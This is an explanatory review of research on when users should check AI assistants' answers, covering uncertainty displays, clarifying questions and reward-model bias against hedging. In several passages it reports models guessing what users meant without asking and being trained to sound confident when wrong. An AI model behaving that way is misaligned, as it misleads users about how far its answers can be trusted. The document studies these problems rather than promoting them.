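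As a simplified example, suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. All ten are right in only about 60% of runs. When a check finds an error, the agent redoes the first wrong step and every step after it, at a minute per step. With one check at the end, this takes 2.4 minutes on average, assuming the agent makes no new mistakes. Adding a check after step five cuts the average to 1.4 minutes. The extra check therefore saves time if it takes less than about a minute, or somewhat longer if it also shortens the search for the error.

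In an experiment with 48 people who repaired a simulated agent's mistakes, the schedule of checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The saving would be smaller for a more reliable agent, since extra checks only add time when there are no errors to find. The method also counts the time the agent spends redoing its work as the user's time, although a user who does something else meanwhile loses little of it.

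The calculation also assumes that each step is either right or wrong. In an earlier part of the research, an agent booked a hotel that cost slightly more than another but had better transport connections. Participants found it hard to say whether this was a mistake, and no estimate of *p* could have settled that for them.

### Facts, intentions and taste

The right hotel depends on what the user wants, while the location of a setting is a fact. A percentage suits a question of fact because the answer can be proved right or wrong, so "90%" has a definite meaning that people can test.

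Even for factual questions, users can't tell from a percentage what kind of check would help. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or missing information in the situation itself. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two patients with identical symptoms, one with flu and the other with an allergy. An assistant might be 60% sure of flu because it knows little medicine, in which case checking a textbook would help. But it might also be 60% sure because six in ten people with these symptoms have flu. Checking a textbook would then catch none of the errors (*d* is zero), and the patient would need a test. It would be more useful for the assistant to say "60% likely to be flu, but these symptoms can't distinguish it from an allergy"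 than to give the number alone.

Uncertainty about what the user meant is different, because the user already has the missing information. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Every sentence may be true, and the answer is still useless. If an assistant has a 60% chance of having understood the question, and its answer is 95% likely to be right for the meaning it chose, the chance that the user gets what they need is about

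0.6 × 0.95 = 57%.

Displaying "95%" would accurately describe the facts but badly mislead the user about how useful the answer is. "57%" would be better, but the user might then go to a reference book when they could remove most of the uncertainty by telling the assistant a few more words.

Current models often guess what a user means instead of asking. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once without the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, their error rate was about 13 percentage points higher than for the full questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to the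 full ones, a difference that chance could explain, so the hedges gave users almost no sign that the model had guessed what they meant. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification, so they might ask more often in ordinary use.

Some tasks have no single right answer. Labeling a joke "80% sure" is meaningless unless the number predicts whether this particular user will laugh, and an assistant would need a lot of feedback to predict that well. For a user making a choice, it is more useful to see the alternatives and what each would involve, such as a cheaper hotel with a longer journey. Many requests combine several kinds of uncertainty. An email to a customer might contain a delivery date that could be wrong, a promise the user may not have intended, and a tone that is a matter of taste. With one percentage for the whole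 email, the user wouldn't know whether to look up the date, clarify the promise or rewrite the opening.

### What clarifying questions change

If the user has the missing information, the system can ask for it instead of showing a percentage. Zheng and colleagues tested how asking affects the way people treat the answer. Each of their 180 participants worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or having a smart lock installed. Half of the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their replies.

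Every decision also came with three fixed requirements. Each participant saw three recommendations, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart lock task, for instance, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within one.

| | No questions | Two questions |
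|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

When the assistant asked questions, participants felt that it understood their requirements and preferences better, and they asked for changes based on personal preference in 11% of cases instead of 19%. Part of the rise in accepted recommendations is therefore a real improvement, since people who had answered no questions received options chosen at random.

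But participants also accepted more flawed recommendations, especially when the broken requirement concerned something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of these recommendations unchanged, versus 43% when the flaw was elsewhere, and named the error in 23% of cases, compared with 37%. People may have felt that a topic was settled once they had discussed it, or they may have seen their own choice in the text and stopped reading. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every participant who answered questions also received a recommendation that followed the answers.

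The checking rule helps judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile. If an assistant's recommendations were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did here, then for every 1,000 recommendations the questions would lead people to accept about 135 more correct ones and 13 more flawed ones. That is worthwhile for earbuds that the buyer can return, but perhaps not for a lease. Participants' choices had no lasting consequences for them, so *L* was close to zero. People spending their own money would probably check more carefully, with or without questions.

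Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should check its answer most thoroughly on the topics it has asked about. It could also make the limits of the exchange clear, for example by saying, "This fits your wish to install it yourself, but delivery takes two weeks." This would keep the benefit of the question and reveal the mistake, if the assistant had noticed it.

### Methods tested on the wrong questions

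Researchers have developed many ways to estimate a language model's uncertainty, often with the stated aim of helping users know when to trust it. Devic and colleagues examined 40 of these methods and argue that the field's tests reveal little about whether they help users.

Their first objection is that the test questions differ from what people ask in practice. Of the 22 question sets used in at least two of the methods' papers, 17 tested factual knowledge, reading or common sense, and 15 were multiple choice or similar. But only 6.3% of the requests in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations, were factual questions. Only two sets were connected to a real task, had realistic questions and were hard enough for people to want help, and both came from Google searches. None covered decisions in which a mistake would do serious harm. In terms of the checking rule, researchers have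 measured *p* almost entirely on questions where *L* is negligible.

The 6.3% figure overstates the mismatch, because a request for a travel plan or a business letter isn't a factual question, even though its answer contains many facts. The lack of high-stakes tests is harder to justify.

Only one of the question sets was deliberately ambiguous, so a method can do well on the others without representing any doubt about what the user meant. Performance may also drop when users ask about things the developers did not anticipate. Of the 19 methods that learn their settings from sample data, the papers report tests on questions unlike those samples for only ten.

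Devic and colleagues also dispute that lower calibration error means better decisions. They cite an experiment in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice, and theoretical work showing that good calibration doesn't guarantee a benefit when a person combines the advice with their own judgment. The experiments on assistants support this view, since better confidence information seldom made people's answers more accurate. Devic and colleagues propose comparing people who have advice and an uncertainty display, people who have only the advice, and people who have neither.

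One possible objection to studies with people is that researchers have to solve the simple technical problems first. Devic and colleagues answer with the history of explainable AI, a field that worked on explanations for years before experiments showed that they sometimes made people's decisions worse. Another objection is that such studies are slow and expensive. They reply that a bad system is worse, and point to software for detecting sepsis that performed so poorly in hospitals that staff tried to keep it out of their decisions. Both replies are reasonable, but researchers can still use tests without people. A signal that can't separate right answers from wrong ones won't help anyone, so these tests can rule out bad methods before participants spend time on them, though they can't show that the remaining methods are useful.

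### Do people prefer confident answers?

A display that helps users may still be bad for business if people like an assistant less when it admits doubt. Some of the evidence comes from reward models, programs that learn to predict which answers people prefer and whose scores are used to train assistants. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and compared the scores from five reward models. An ideal model would rank a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last.

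All five models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained with such scores would learn to sound sure even when it is wrong. The researchers greatly reduced the bias by removing the part of the model's internal signal that corresponds to hedging, so developers don't have to accept it.

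These scores are only indirect evidence about people. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a careful, accurate one, and that models learn their tone from this, but it reports no new measurements. In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), however, 98 people judged 40 claims with optional advice in eight styles, and the style they liked most offered loosely related context instead of a verdict. They preferred it to direct, confident advice, although the direct style was one of the two with the largest gains in accuracy. Each style was used for a different set of five claims, so the claims themselves may have influenced the ratings, and none of the styles simply added a hedge. The least popular style was disliked largely because it took too much time, which suggests that people may object more to the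 effort doubt causes than to the doubt itself.

Developers also have a reason to discourage expressions of uncertainty, even if users would welcome them. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher on these tests than an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". A company that competes on these scores is therefore at a disadvantage if its model expresses uncertainty.

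All this creates pressure in training and testing, but it doesn't prove that any company has left out a confidence display because customers disliked it. The displays' poor record in experiments would be reason enough to leave them out. The pressure seems to act in the wrong situations. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. By the checking rule, users most need to know the chance of an error when a situation is severe.

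### Drivers don't all want the same thing either

Driving and using an AI assistant are less different than they may seem. People buy automated cars partly to save time, and drivers in Kunze's study resented a display that kept interrupting their side task. A driver with a deadline will mind spending ten minutes watching the road much more than one with nothing else to do.

Suppose a crash would be as bad for a driver as losing 1,000 hours, and ten minutes of watching the road would prevent it. Under the rule, watching is worthwhile if the chance of a crash in that time is above 10/60,000, or one in 6,000. For a busier driver, who values those ten minutes as much as the first driver values an hour, the threshold is one in 1,000. Both should watch if thick fog raises the chance to one in 100, and watching isn't worthwhile for either if the chance is one in a million in clear air. They disagree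 only when the chance is between one in 6,000 and one in 1,000. The two users of the assistant, however, disagree about whether to check any answer with a confidence between 40% and 97.5%, a range that probably includes most answers.

Drivers also don't get to decide alone when checking is worth it, since a crash can injure other people. UN Regulation 171 requires prompts for every Level 2 driver who looks away, however valuable their time. Most of an assistant's mistakes harm the person who chose not to check, but some harm someone else, such as a wrong dose for a patient or a false statement in a reference for a former employee. A user who considers only their own loss will check this kind of work too rarely.

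An assistant built for a single job is closer to a car in this respect. The designers of a tool that checks hospital prescriptions know roughly how much harm an error would do and how long a pharmacist needs to look something up, so they can choose one threshold for all users. They couldn't do this for a general chatbot, because they wouldn't know what people would use each answer for.
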